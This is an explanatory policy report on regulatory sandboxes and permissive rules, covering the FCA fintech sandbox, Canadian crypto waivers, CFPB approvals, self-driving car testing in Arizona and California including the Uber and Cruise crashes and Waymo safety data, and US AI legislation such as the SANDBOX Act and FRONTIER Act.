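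Timing is a more serious difficulty, because a firm might apply to the sandbox just as its product becomes good enough to attract investors, or delay raising money until it has been accepted. Cornelli and colleagues raised both possibilities. They found no unusual change in funding before firms entered, which counts against both, but they still warned that entry was not random.

They also matched sandbox firms with similar fintechs that never entered. About 75 percent of the sandbox firms were still operating in early 2022, compared with 60 percent of the matched firms. This is weaker evidence, because the economists could match firms on age, location, industry and the chief executive's gender but not on the quality of their ideas.

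None of these results measures safety. A firm can raise money and survive for years while selling something bad for its customers. The economists wrote that their results did not necessarily mean sandboxes made society better off, because running one often costs public money and helping young firms raise capital is only one of several objectives. They had no systematic data on the firms' revenues or customers.

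### A stamp of approval

Investors may fund a sandbox firm because it now understands the rules, or because they take its acceptance as a sign that the FCA thinks well of it. Learning the rules should make a firm safer for customers, but investors who treat acceptance as an endorsement are reading too much into it, because the FCA does not focus on a firm's chances of business success when it considers applications.

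Cornelli and colleagues found some evidence that firms benefited from the case officer's advice. Entering the sandbox helped a firm only about half as much if its chief executive already had a background in law and so presumably needed less advice. Small and young firms gained most, and foreign and first-time investors increased their funding more than others did. These investors know least about a firm, so their response fits either explanation, and the economists could not rule out that the sandbox's stamp of approval was responsible.

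If sandbox firms benefit partly because admission signals the FCA's approval, some of that benefit may come at the expense of their rivals. An equally good firm that the FCA rejected, or that never applied, would have to explain to investors why it wasn't in the sandbox.

### What is known about harm to customers

There is much less evidence on harm. In its 2017 report, the FCA stated that every test had followed its standard safeguards, but it did not count complaints or customers' losses. The report therefore gives little information about what happened to the people in the trials.

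The law professor Hilary Allen reviewed ten years of evidence in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) and found "scant—if any—hard evidence" that sandboxes had improved public welfare. She points out that existing research measures firms' funding, survival and patents. She thinks regulators should make new products conform to existing protections instead of relaxing them.

Allen gives no example of a customer who lost money in a British trial, though one would have helped her argument. This is mildly reassuring but not conclusive, because the regulator has not published a count of such cases and newspapers would be unlikely to report small losses in a small trial.

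Her main objection is that firms help to write the terms that replace the ordinary rules. Firms may not understand the harm their products could do, or may not care, and regulators who know less about the technology are badly placed to argue with them. The published British examples do not fit this description well, because a guaranteed refund or capital above the legal minimum gives customers more protection than they would get from an ordinary firm. The objection has more force where a regulator keeps the special terms in place after the trial, as happened in Canada.

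Allen also doubts that sandboxes teach regulators much. Firms that already comply with the law have no reason to apply, and neither do firms that insist the law does not cover them, so the regulator studies an unrepresentative group of volunteers. Its staff also have a reason to be lenient, because the agency will look foolish if a firm it publicly chose fails.

Regulators can learn about new products more cheaply than by running a sandbox. UNSGSA and CCAF's *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech* (2019), a report by the office of a United Nations advocate for access to finance and a research center at Cambridge, looked at whether sandboxes bring financial services to people who lack them. It concluded that they were "neither necessary nor sufficient" for that purpose. Regulators could answer most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live trial,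 often through an innovation office that advises firms. Nearly two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the staff and money a sandbox would take.

That finding weakens the case for relaxing rules at all, since it suggests that much of the benefit comes from the advice. The criticism applies less to the British sandbox than to most, because advice made up so much of it. Even so, British fintech might have done well without the sandbox, since fintech companies in the United States raised almost half of the world's fintech funding over the decade to 2019 with very little help from sandboxes.

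### Canada's crypto platforms

The clearest account of a sandbox affecting customers' safety comes from Canada. When QuadrigaCX, then the country's largest cryptocurrency trading platform, collapsed in 2019, its customers lost at least C$169 million, mostly because its founder had been trading against them with money that did not exist. Quadriga had never registered with a securities regulator.

Canadian securities regulators used their sandbox to bring other platforms under supervision. Sarro (2025), in *Sandbox Fictions*, found that this reduced the worst danger, that a platform's managers would steal or carelessly lose their clients' money and assets. The regulators knew what to look for because traditional brokers pose the same danger.

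Regulators did worse with less familiar risks. According to Sarro, they tended to act only when a risk resembled one they knew from ordinary securities trading, or after it had hurt enough people to embarrass the regulators. Firms and regulators were supposed to learn about new risks together during the trial, but mostly did not.

The special terms also outlasted the sandbox. When the trial period ended, the platforms still could not comply with ordinary securities law, and the regulators kept waiving the rules rather than shut down businesses that by then had customers and employees. In early 2025, 19 platforms were operating under individual waivers, and the terms sometimes differed between platforms with no public explanation. During 2023 and 2024 the regulators tolerated trading in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, even though their own public statements suggested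 that the waivers did not allow it.

Whether the waivers made Canadians less safe depends on what would have happened without them. They exposed customers to risks that an enforced ban would have prevented, but they made customers safer if the alternative was more unregistered platforms like Quadriga. That alternative is at least realistic, since Quadriga operated for about five years before it failed. It does not justify leaving the waivers' terms unexplained, or never replacing them with general rules that every platform must follow.

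Collingridge warned that technologies become harder to control once they are established, and the same applies to a regulator's experiments. The FCA could end Laka's trial with little disruption, but no Canadian regulator could close a large trading platform so easily.

### Arizona and the problem of borders

American financial firms usually need a license from each state where they do business. In 2018 Arizona became the first state to open a fintech sandbox, which lets a firm test its product on a limited number of customers without a full state license. Tests can last up to two years, with a possible one-year extension. The firm must keep records of the test and report any testing failure or data breach to the state attorney general, whose office runs the program. Arizona's consumer protection laws still apply.

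Arizona's sandbox is sensibly designed, but few firms have used it. By April 2025 it had one participant and 13 alumni, according to Allen. Arizona's permission doesn't exempt a firm from federal law or the laws of the other 49 states, so it does little for a company that hopes to sell nationally. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Sandboxes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025) counted financial sandboxes in at least ten states.

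Regulators have tried to solve the same problem between countries. In 2019 the FCA and other agencies launched the Global Financial Innovation Network, which would let a firm test in several countries at once. It opened for applications in October 2020 and received 38. Twenty-three regulators took part, and an applicant had to satisfy the criteria of every country where it wanted to test. Nine applications passed the assessment, and two firms reached a live trial. The network had not run a second round by 2025.

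Harmonizing the rules would make such trials easier. Allen observes that it would also remove one reason governments like sandboxes, because a country cannot advertise itself as unusually welcoming to innovators if its rules match everyone else's.

### The American consumer bureau

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) went further than the FCA by offering firms in its sandbox protection from liability as well as a trial. Under a 2019 policy, it could declare that a firm's product complied with a particular law on lending, credit discrimination or electronic payments. The firm then had a safe harbor from liability under that law for anything it did in good faith within the terms of the approval.

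The CFPB gave one of these approvals to Payactiv, which advances workers part of their pay before payday, and gave none to its competitors. The bureau later found evidence that Payactiv's marketing misrepresented the approval as an endorsement. In June 2022 it told the company that it was considering ending the approval, and Payactiv asked the bureau to end it.

A second program, under which the CFPB sent firms "no-action letters", had a larger effect. In 2017 the bureau promised Upstart that it would not enforce the law against credit discrimination over the company's use of AI to judge loan applicants. Other lenders had similar models, but Upstart became the market leader, and outside observers took the letter as confirmation that its model was legal. The CFPB renewed the letter in November 2020, and Upstart went public the next month. In 2021 it arranged 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion.

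Test results supported the CFPB's no-action letter to Upstart. The results, which the CFPB published in 2019, showed that Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional one, at average interest rates 16 percent lower. But advocacy groups objected to its use of applicants' education, including which university they had attended. Upstart agreed to an independent monitor, who found "statistically and practically significant" differences in approval that put Black applicants at a disadvantage. Such a gap is not automatically illegal, because a lender may be able to justify it. The monitor and Upstart could not agree on how to decide whether this gap was justified, and the arrangement ended with the question unresolved.

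The CFPB ended the letter in June 2022, while the monitor was still at work. Upstart had wanted to change its model substantially, which required the bureau's permission under the letter. The bureau did not have time to study the changes, so Upstart asked it to end the letter. By then the company was well established and could operate without the letter.

The bureau let both policies expire that September. The ICBA (2022), a small-bank trade group that had supported them, reported that the bureau believed the policies had not led to innovation that helped consumers. The CFPB tried again in its *Policy Statement on Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025), with much stricter terms. It would never approve only one firm on a topic, and would invite the applicant's competitors to apply. Firms could not mention an approval in their marketing. The public would have 60 days to comment on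 each application, and an approval would lapse automatically if the firm changed its product without permission.

Each of these terms addresses a problem that had arisen with Payactiv or Upstart, so the CFPB learned from its experiment. But the bureau's leadership changed within weeks, and it withdrew the policy on May 12, 2025, four months after issuing it, according to *Policy Statement on Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025), a page kept by the consumer law group NCLC.

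| Scheme | Protection relaxed | What still restrained the firm | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA sandbox | Full authorization before the first sale | Basic conditions, binding limits, tailored safeguards and an exit plan | Most firms in the first cohort with restricted authorization moved on to full authorization |
| Canadian crypto platforms | Parts of securities law | Conditions on each platform, including protection of clients' assets | 19 platforms still on individual waivers in early 2025 |
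| Arizona | State licensing | Capped customers and state consumer protection law | 13 alumni by April 2025 |
| CFPB approvals | Liability under a named consumer law | The terms of the approval, and all other laws | Policy expired in 2022; its replacement lasted four months |

Sandboxes remain popular despite this record. Arizona was still advertising for applicants in 2026. In June, Public Citizen published Elizabeth Skerry's fact sheet *Regulatory Sandboxes in Financial Services, Fintech, and AI*, which urged Congress to reject two bills. One was meant to create sandboxes for financial firms' AI products. Skerry relied mainly on Allen's review and the Canadian waivers.

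### How much a small trial protects

Defenders of sandboxes argue that a small trial limits harm by design, and the arithmetic supports this while the trial lasts. If 500 customers can each lose at most £200, total losses cannot exceed £100,000, and a firm can set that much aside before it starts. The same fault in a product with 500,000 customers could cost £100 million. In the terms of the drug example, a sandbox reduces both the harm a bad product does each year and the time before somebody stops it.

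A small trial is much worse at showing whether a product is safe to sell to everyone. Suppose a fault hurts one customer in a thousand. The chance that it hurts none of the 500 people in a trial is about 61 percent (0.999^500), so the trial would probably not reveal the fault. If the firm then grew to 500,000 customers, the fault would hurt about 500 of them.

Six months is also a short time to test a financial product. A lender's customers may not default until the next recession, and AIG's credit default swaps would have passed any six-month trial in 2005. The FCA's tests were well suited to finding out whether people understood a product, whether the software worked and whether anyone wanted it, but they could reveal little about how a firm would behave under strain.

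Customers' safety therefore depends a lot on what happens when the trial ends. A firm like Laka that moves on to full authorization comes under the ordinary rules before it has many customers, so the usual safeguards still apply to any fault the trial missed. The risk is greater when a firm keeps its special terms after the trial, or appears to have a regulator's approval, because it can then grow far beyond the size that made the trial safe. Arizona's limit on customers and the CFPB's ban on advertising an approval each address one part of this risk. Neither would have forced the Canadian regulators to replace 19 sets of waivers with a rule.

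## Self-driving cars: permissive state rules and federal guidance since 2015

Testing a self-driving car on public roads puts pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers at risk, and unlike the customers in a fintech trial, they have not chosen the product. In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, and the states license drivers and make traffic law. Neither set of rules was written for self-driving cars, so each state had to decide whether to ask for evidence of safety before allowing them on its roads.

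### Arizona, Washington and California

In August 2015 Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, ordered state agencies to "support the testing and operation of self-driving vehicles on public roads", as quoted by the law firm Tiffany & Bosco. He also told them to remove unnecessary regulations that hindered the technology, according to Yuma News Now. DeArman's *The Wild, Wild West*, a case study in the *Arizona Law Review*, quotes Ducey as saying that his support was about "innovation, economic growth, and most importantly, public safety". As with TSCA, the stated priority was safety, but nobody was responsible for checking whether a company's cars were safe.

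The law firm Snell & Wilmer lists the order's four rules for pilot programs. The developer had to authorize the operator, the operator needed a driver's license and a way to direct the car if it needed help, and the owner had to show proof of insurance. The governor's office thought stricter rules would raise costs, delay the technology and reduce competition.

In December 2016, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Uber's self-driving cars off the streets of San Francisco because the ride-hailing company would not apply for permits. The next day, Uber announced that it was taking up Arizona's offer and moving the cars there. In its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016), the Arizona Department of Transportation welcomed the company and advertised that "there are no special permits or licensing required".

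The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle standards, also took a permissive approach. In 2017 it published guidance that listed 12 safety areas for developers to consider and invited them to report on how they were handling each one. Developers did not have to submit a report, and NHTSA would not approve or reject the reports it received. Under the guidance, developers were only "encouraged to consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor the attention of the person behind the wheel.

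California has required permits to test self-driving cars since 2014. To test with a person in the driver's seat, a company must train its operators, test first in controlled conditions and report crashes. It must also file a yearly count of disengagements, when the operator or the car ended automated driving. The DMV publishes these reports. By January 2019 the DMV had issued 62 such permits, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Only 16 companies had sent NHTSA a voluntary report by late that year.

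California's reporting is flawed because a company can lower its disengagement count by letting the car keep driving when a person should take over.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place with no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo with one operator in the driver's seat, approached at about 44 miles per hour and was traveling at 39 when it hit her.

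The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | What the car's system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
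| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Recognized an imminent collision and began a one-second pause on braking |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

Uber's engineers had not programmed the system to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it never calculated that she was walking steadily into the car's path.

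The engineers had added the one-second pause because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If the system could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, it would not brake hard just to soften the impact. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures shows that the car could have stopped in time if it had started braking when the system first classified Herzberg as a bicycle. It was then about 160 feet away and needed about 140 feet to stop within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake.

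The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the computer was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for which to follow if the systems sent conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The automatic braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber fixed both problems and kept Volvo's braking on.

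That left the operator as the main safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked up about one second before the impact. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and people who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, a well-known problem called automation complacency.

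Uber had made this more likely. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each car, but it then cut the crew to one so that it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety department or formal safety plan. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the video. Even so, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year.

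The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgment. It also blamed the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight". The state had never asked Uber how it would keep its operators attentive. The NTSB recommended that the state require a plan for doing so, and have experts review it, before allowing any tests.

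Arizona did not adopt that approach. Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but by late 2019 another company could still have tested exactly as Uber had. Ducey's chief of staff told the Arizona Daily Star that allowing the tests had not been wrong. In 2021 the legislature wrote much of Ducey's updated 2018 order into law. That order had asked companies running cars with nobody inside to confirm in writing that they met a few conditions, but the state had no process for checking these statements.

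Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

A permit might not have saved Herzberg. Uber obtained one in California in 2017 and was testing in San Francisco at the time of the crash, so California's conditions had not forced it to set up a safety department or keep a second operator. Pennsylvania's guidance, which state officials said the crash had influenced, went further. Under it, a company testing above 25 miles per hour needs two people in the car or an operator with enhanced training. The scheme is voluntary, but all six companies testing there had applied by late 2019 because they valued the state's approval.

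### Cruise in San Francisco

A serious crash also happened in California, which had stricter rules. In August 2023 a state commission let Cruise and Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars were blocking fire engines but had no power to stop the expansion. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

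On October 2, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The car braked but hit her and stopped. Its system misread the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, declaring the cars unsafe for the public and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had not initially shown officials the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this, but a law firm it hired found that its staff had relied on the video, played over a poor internet connection, and had not pointed out the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days after the suspension, and its chief executive resigned the next month. Cruise later paid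 federal penalties over incomplete crash reports, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

California took 22 days to suspend Cruise, longer than Arizona had taken to stop Uber. California's advantage was that it had a legal basis for demanding information, could suspend a company for giving a misleading account, and could set conditions for its return. The permit process had not revealed the fault that injured the woman. Cruise had not prepared the car for that situation, and a regulator reading an application would probably have missed it too.

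### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo provides the strongest evidence that self-driving cars can make roads safer. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that, by the company's latest figures, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) puts the difference at 841 crashes, which implies that Waymo had about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

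The second number is an estimate, so the result depends on how Waymo calculates it. Waymo's researchers say they start with police-reported crashes involving ordinary passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, and divide by the miles people drove there. They then give more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most, because busy streets produce more crashes. Finally, they raise the human figure to account for unreported crashes. NHTSA has estimated that people do not report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police.

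The last step is the easiest to dispute. Without it, the estimate for human drivers would fall from 1,025 injury crashes to about 700, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82 percent to about 73 percent. Even 73 percent is a large advantage, and it is probably an underestimate, because Waymo has to report minor crashes that human drivers often don't report.

Waymo chooses the method and is the only source for its mileage, but outsiders can check much of the rest because companies must send their crash reports to NHTSA, which publishes them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, did so in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It read the description of each Waymo crash and kept only those that a person would typically have reported to the police, about 22 percent of 736 crashes according to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash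 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. Waymo's rate was 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same four cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives the reduction in injury crashes as 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's own result.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes two limits of the study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, and they often travel empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. Empty cars may account for some of the gap in injuries but not for most of the gap in crashes overall.

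This study's city results don't show whether Arizona's looser rules affected safety. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but it was 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, which is under the same California rules as San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the differences between cities may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers, on a small sample.

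The average human driver may not be the right comparison, because that group includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. A 2024 study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo used insurance claims instead of police reports to assess 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving. Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than people driving recent models with modern safety equipment, so old cars do not explain Waymo's better record.

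It is not yet clear whether Waymo prevents deaths. US road crashes kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven, so about three deaths would be expected if humans had driven Waymo's 271 million miles. That is too few for a reliable comparison. *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes, which makes fewer deaths likely.

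### Freeways, school buses and recalls

A good average safety record can hide mistakes that a human driver would rarely make. In 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin while children were getting on or off. Waymo recalled its software that December, which usually means sending the cars an update.

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. By the end of the month it had issued two more recalls on a single day, and Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026)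 reported that one did not yet have a fix.

Waymo's safety record on city streets still stands after these incidents, but it doesn't establish that the cars are safe on freeways, where speeds are higher and the cars have driven much less. California could restrict only one kind of driving because Waymo operates under permits with conditions. Waymo's pause was nationwide, as Cruise's had been, so it also affected passengers in Arizona. Arizona therefore gets some of the benefit of California's supervision without contributing to it.

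### Mandatory crash reports

Researchers can check Waymo's claims largely because of an order NHTSA issued in June 2021. It requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and many crashes involving driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and brake but need constant supervision. The order applies if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company cannot avoid reporting by having the system switch off just before impact. Before the order, the United States had no national count of such crashes, and California's reports were the best public source.

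In April 2025 the Trump administration announced a framework for self-driving cars with three principles, one of which was to "unleash innovation by removing unnecessary regulatory barriers". NHTSA kept the reporting order but relaxed it, giving companies five days instead of one to report a serious crash. Companies no longer have to report a minor crash of a self-driving car if it caused less than $1,000 of damage, or a crash of a supervised system that led only to a tow.

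The order's gaps matter more than its new deadlines. It does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. A company can also ask NHTSA to withhold its descriptions of crashes as confidential, as Tesla did in 2025 for its robotaxis. The insurance institute's method depends on reading those descriptions, so it would not have worked for Tesla. The institute wants a standard national system that covers both crashes and mileage.

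Federal law also limits how many cars a company can sell that don't meet standards written for human drivers, such as those that assume a brake pedal. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 a year per manufacturer. In 2025 it promised faster decisions on exemptions and let Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, demonstrate a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals on public roads. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill debated in 2026, would raise the limit to 90,000. It would also require companies to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that their system is safe enough, and would preempt state rules on how the systems perform. A similar bill passed the House in 2017, but the Senate never voted on it.

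### Rules or company practice?

Uber and Waymo both tested in the Phoenix area in 2018 under the same Arizona order, so the state's rules cannot explain why their safety records differed so much. Their practices explain it better. In 2013 Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, let employees use a prototype that drove itself on highways. Its cameras recorded them putting on makeup and napping, and Google gave up on selling a system that relied on a person to take over. Uber cut the crew in each of its test cars to one person in 2017.

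Their technology was also at very different stages. Days after the crash, *The New York Times* reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions by the operator. Waymo reported to California that its cars had driven about 5,600 miles per disengagement in 2017. The companies counted differently, but that could not explain so large a gap. Arizona required neither figure, so the public could compare them only because California had made Waymo publish its figure and someone had leaked Uber's.

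Rules still matter, because Arizona's let the least careful developer onto the road on the same terms as the most careful one. Waymo also held California permits throughout, so its habits did not develop under Arizona's rules alone. But Cruise held every required permit and still handled a crash badly.

Arizona's approach had some benefits. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, almost three years before California let it charge for such rides throughout San Francisco. By October 2023 it had driven about 7 million driverless miles, most of them in Arizona. If its later advantage of about three fewer injury crashes per million miles also held in those years, it prevented roughly 20 injury crashes. The experience probably mattered more, because Waymo used it to develop cars that now drive far more miles, but nobody knows how much later the company would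 have reached this point under stricter rules.

A rule aimed at Uber's weaknesses would have put little of that benefit at risk. Arizona could have required test cars with an operator to carry a second person or a device that monitors the operator's attention, without changing the rules for cars with nobody inside. Uber's cars had both safeguards when they returned to public roads in Pittsburgh nine months after the crash.

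## Pro-innovation provisions in AI law and policy, 2023 to 2026

Arizona let companies test self-driving cars without a special permit. No federal statute requires an AI developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. In August 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without the subject's consent.

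The United States has no broad federal AI law to make exceptions to, so American proposals mostly target state laws or older rules that apply to AI products, such as those on medicine and lending. The European Union passed a broad AI law in 2024 and has since postponed much of it.

### Waivers of federal rules

In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the *SANDBOX Act*. It would let companies apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for waivers of almost any federal agency's rules while they tested an AI product or sold it "on a limited basis". The bill's stated purposes are AI development, economic opportunity, jobs and innovation. They include no safety aim, whereas Congress put one beside innovation in the chemicals law of 1976 and the derivatives law of 2000.

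An applicant would describe the foreseeable risks, explain how it would reduce them and argue that the benefits outweighed them, but would not have to submit test results. The agency responsible for the rule would then have 90 days to decide and could ask for 30 more. If the agency missed the deadline, OSTP would presume it had no objection. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to OSTP's director, who could approve the waiver anyway.

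The presumption matters because agencies often miss deadlines, as the EPA has with most of its reviews of new chemicals. Under Cruz's bill, an agency that slow would lose most of its influence.

A waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it four times, for up to ten years in total. OSTP would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company was breaking its agreement. The company would not have to show that its product had worked. The whole program would end after 12 years.

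The company would also be the main source of information about harm. It would have 72 hours to report an incident that hurt a consumer's health, caused economic damage or involved an unfair or deceptive practice. The bill defines a risk of economic damage as one likely to cause "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer". A ruinous loan taken on an AI adviser's recommendation would cause no physical harm, so the company might have to report it only if the advice was unfair or deceptive. OSTP would report known harms to Congress each year. The bill does not limit the number of customers, although that safeguard did the most to contain losses in Britain's financial trials.

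Consumers would keep any existing right to sue for actual damages, so the bill is not a liability shield like Section 230. But it does not mention the fixed or punitive damages that often make a small claim worth bringing.

It also goes further than an ordinary sandbox. OSTP's director could propose a waiver, and any company could apply to use it once it was granted. The director would also send Congress a yearly list of rules to amend or repeal. Congress would vote on them under a fast-track procedure with two hours of debate, so a trial could lead to the permanent removal of a rule.

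The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, a 2026 report from a liberal think tank, describes the bill as an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation. Public Citizen also opposes AI sandboxes. At a hearing, Cruz replied to such criticism that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that AI companies must follow the same laws as everyone else, according to Briefly's *Senator Cruz pitches two-year waiver on AI rules*. He is right that statutes and lawsuits would still apply, but that doesn't answer the objection to OSTP's power to overrule the agency that knows why a rule exists.

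The bill has not become law, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

### Overriding the states

State legislatures have written most of America's AI laws, and Republicans in Washington have repeatedly tried to override them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating similar language, but that attempt also failed.

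In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the "onerous" ones. The attorney general's memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) repeats the president's policy that AI companies must be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation". It also cites the burden on start-ups of complying with 50 different regimes.

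Only Congress, or an agency using power Congress gave it, can cancel a state law, so an executive order cannot. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has made this argument against every federal move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The administration has therefore relied on lawsuits and political pressure.

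The federal government's main lawsuit over state AI laws concerned Colorado, which had passed a law requiring companies to guard against discrimination when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and the federal government joined the suit in April 2026. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes an assistant attorney general who accused the state of forcing ideology into AI products. The state agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considered the company's request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In May the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one. Local businesses had been asking for changes since 2024, so the lawsuit was probably not the only cause.

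Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill that would have required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety and child-protection plans and would have protected whistleblowers. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's leaders that it opposed the bill and did not think amendments could fix it. That pressure was enough to stop the bill, which died that session without any court or legislature having to decide whether its benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

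### The House bills

The most detailed attempt at a compromise came from two members of the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June 2026 they published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. In return, large developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, and outside organizations licensed by the Commerce Department would audit them twice a year. These federal duties would also expire after three years.

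Under the bipartisan AI draft, states could still regulate how people use AI, and their general laws would continue to apply. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on labeling AI-generated content. Sponsors said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws that California, New York and Illinois had passed for the most advanced models.

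Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the draft, the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argued that it would turn a minimum standard for state laws into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wanted a national standard to protect people at least as much as the state laws it replaced.

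Obernolte and Trahan revised the section on advanced models and introduced it in July as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and adds duties as a developer's revenue and AI spending rise.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has begun training a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
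| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Retain a licensed outside organization to assess safety at least every six months |

A developer would have to report a serious safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would send Congress and the president a yearly report that combined the incidents without naming companies. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation, or $365 million a year for one continuing violation. That is about 11 percent of the yearly AI spending of a company that had just reached the top tier.

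The new version covers fewer state laws than the June draft, but its preemption has no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the three state safety laws as targets, although the word "new" might seem to exempt existing laws.

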